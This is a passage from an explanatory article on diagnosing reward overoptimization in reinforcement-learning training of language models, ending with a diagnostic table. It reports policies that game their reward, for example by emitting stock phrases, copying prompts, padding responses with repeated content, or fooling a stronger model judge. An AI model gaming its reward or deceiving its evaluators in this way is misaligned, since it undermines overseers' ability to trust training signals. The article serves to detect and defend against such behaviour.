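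Adding a bonus for prompt-dependent outputs could delay the simplest kind of collapse, because a bare stock phrase would earn less reward and the policy might take a long time to discover copying the prompt. But a high score on the measure would then no longer be good evidence that the policy hasn't collapsed. Keeping the measure out of the reward and using it only to choose when to inspect a run puts much less optimization pressure on it.

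### From an alarm to a diagnosis

Further checks can make up for a weak alarm. In the invented example, an alarm is eight times as likely in an overoptimized run as in a healthy one. If only 1% of runs overoptimize, the alarm raises the probability of overoptimization to 7%. Two more positive checks of the same strength would raise it to 39% and then 84% if their errors were independent. Real checks will have some errors in common, so the probability would rise less.

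The first step is to compare the policy with the reference model. One OLMo2 model that Shao and colleagues tested wrote Python in 98% of its responses before reinforcement learning, so finding the same rate afterward would not mean that the current run created the habit. An earlier stage of training may have created it, so it can help to test older checkpoints too.

If the habit has grown, the engineer can test whether it raises the reward. OpenAI compared rewards for responses with and without goblins, but comparing naturally occurring responses can mislead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right more often when it wrote code, so even a perfect verifier would have given responses with code higher average rewards. Comparing edited responses with their originals avoids much of this problem. The engineer adds the repeated content to responses that lack it, removes it from responses that have it, changes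 nothing else, and scores both versions under the same prompt. When the content can't be removed cleanly, comparing only equally correct responses is a reasonable substitute.

When a model repeats a whole response across prompts, one can compare that response with an ordinary answer to the same prompt. When an exploit varies with the prompt, a change like renaming trains serves the same purpose.

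The last check is to judge quality independently on the prompts where the repetition occurs. *Checking the Checkers* recommends recording a trusted reward alongside the training reward and reporting both the best and the final checkpoint, and it advises against using entropy as a sign of health. A second language model is not necessarily independent. The review describes policies whose outputs won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on a benchmark and also fooled the stronger judge.

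Human raters who don't know which checkpoint wrote which response are safer. With 100 comparisons, a 60–40 split is about two standard errors from even, so this test can detect a large drop but not a small one. The comparison should include earlier checkpoints as well as the reference model, because a model can get worse during training and still beat the one it started from. The policy trained with the box reward did so after losing 8 points, and the distilled student's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 0.2% to 5.4% despite its endless repetition.

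| More common than in the reference model? | Does adding it raise the reward? | Is quality below an earlier checkpoint? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | A habit from before this run |
| Yes | No | No | A harmless habit that spread for another reason |
| Yes | No | Yes | A weak reward signal or another training problem |
| Yes | Yes | No | A reward shortcut, without overoptimization so far |
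| Yes | Yes | Yes | Reward overoptimization |
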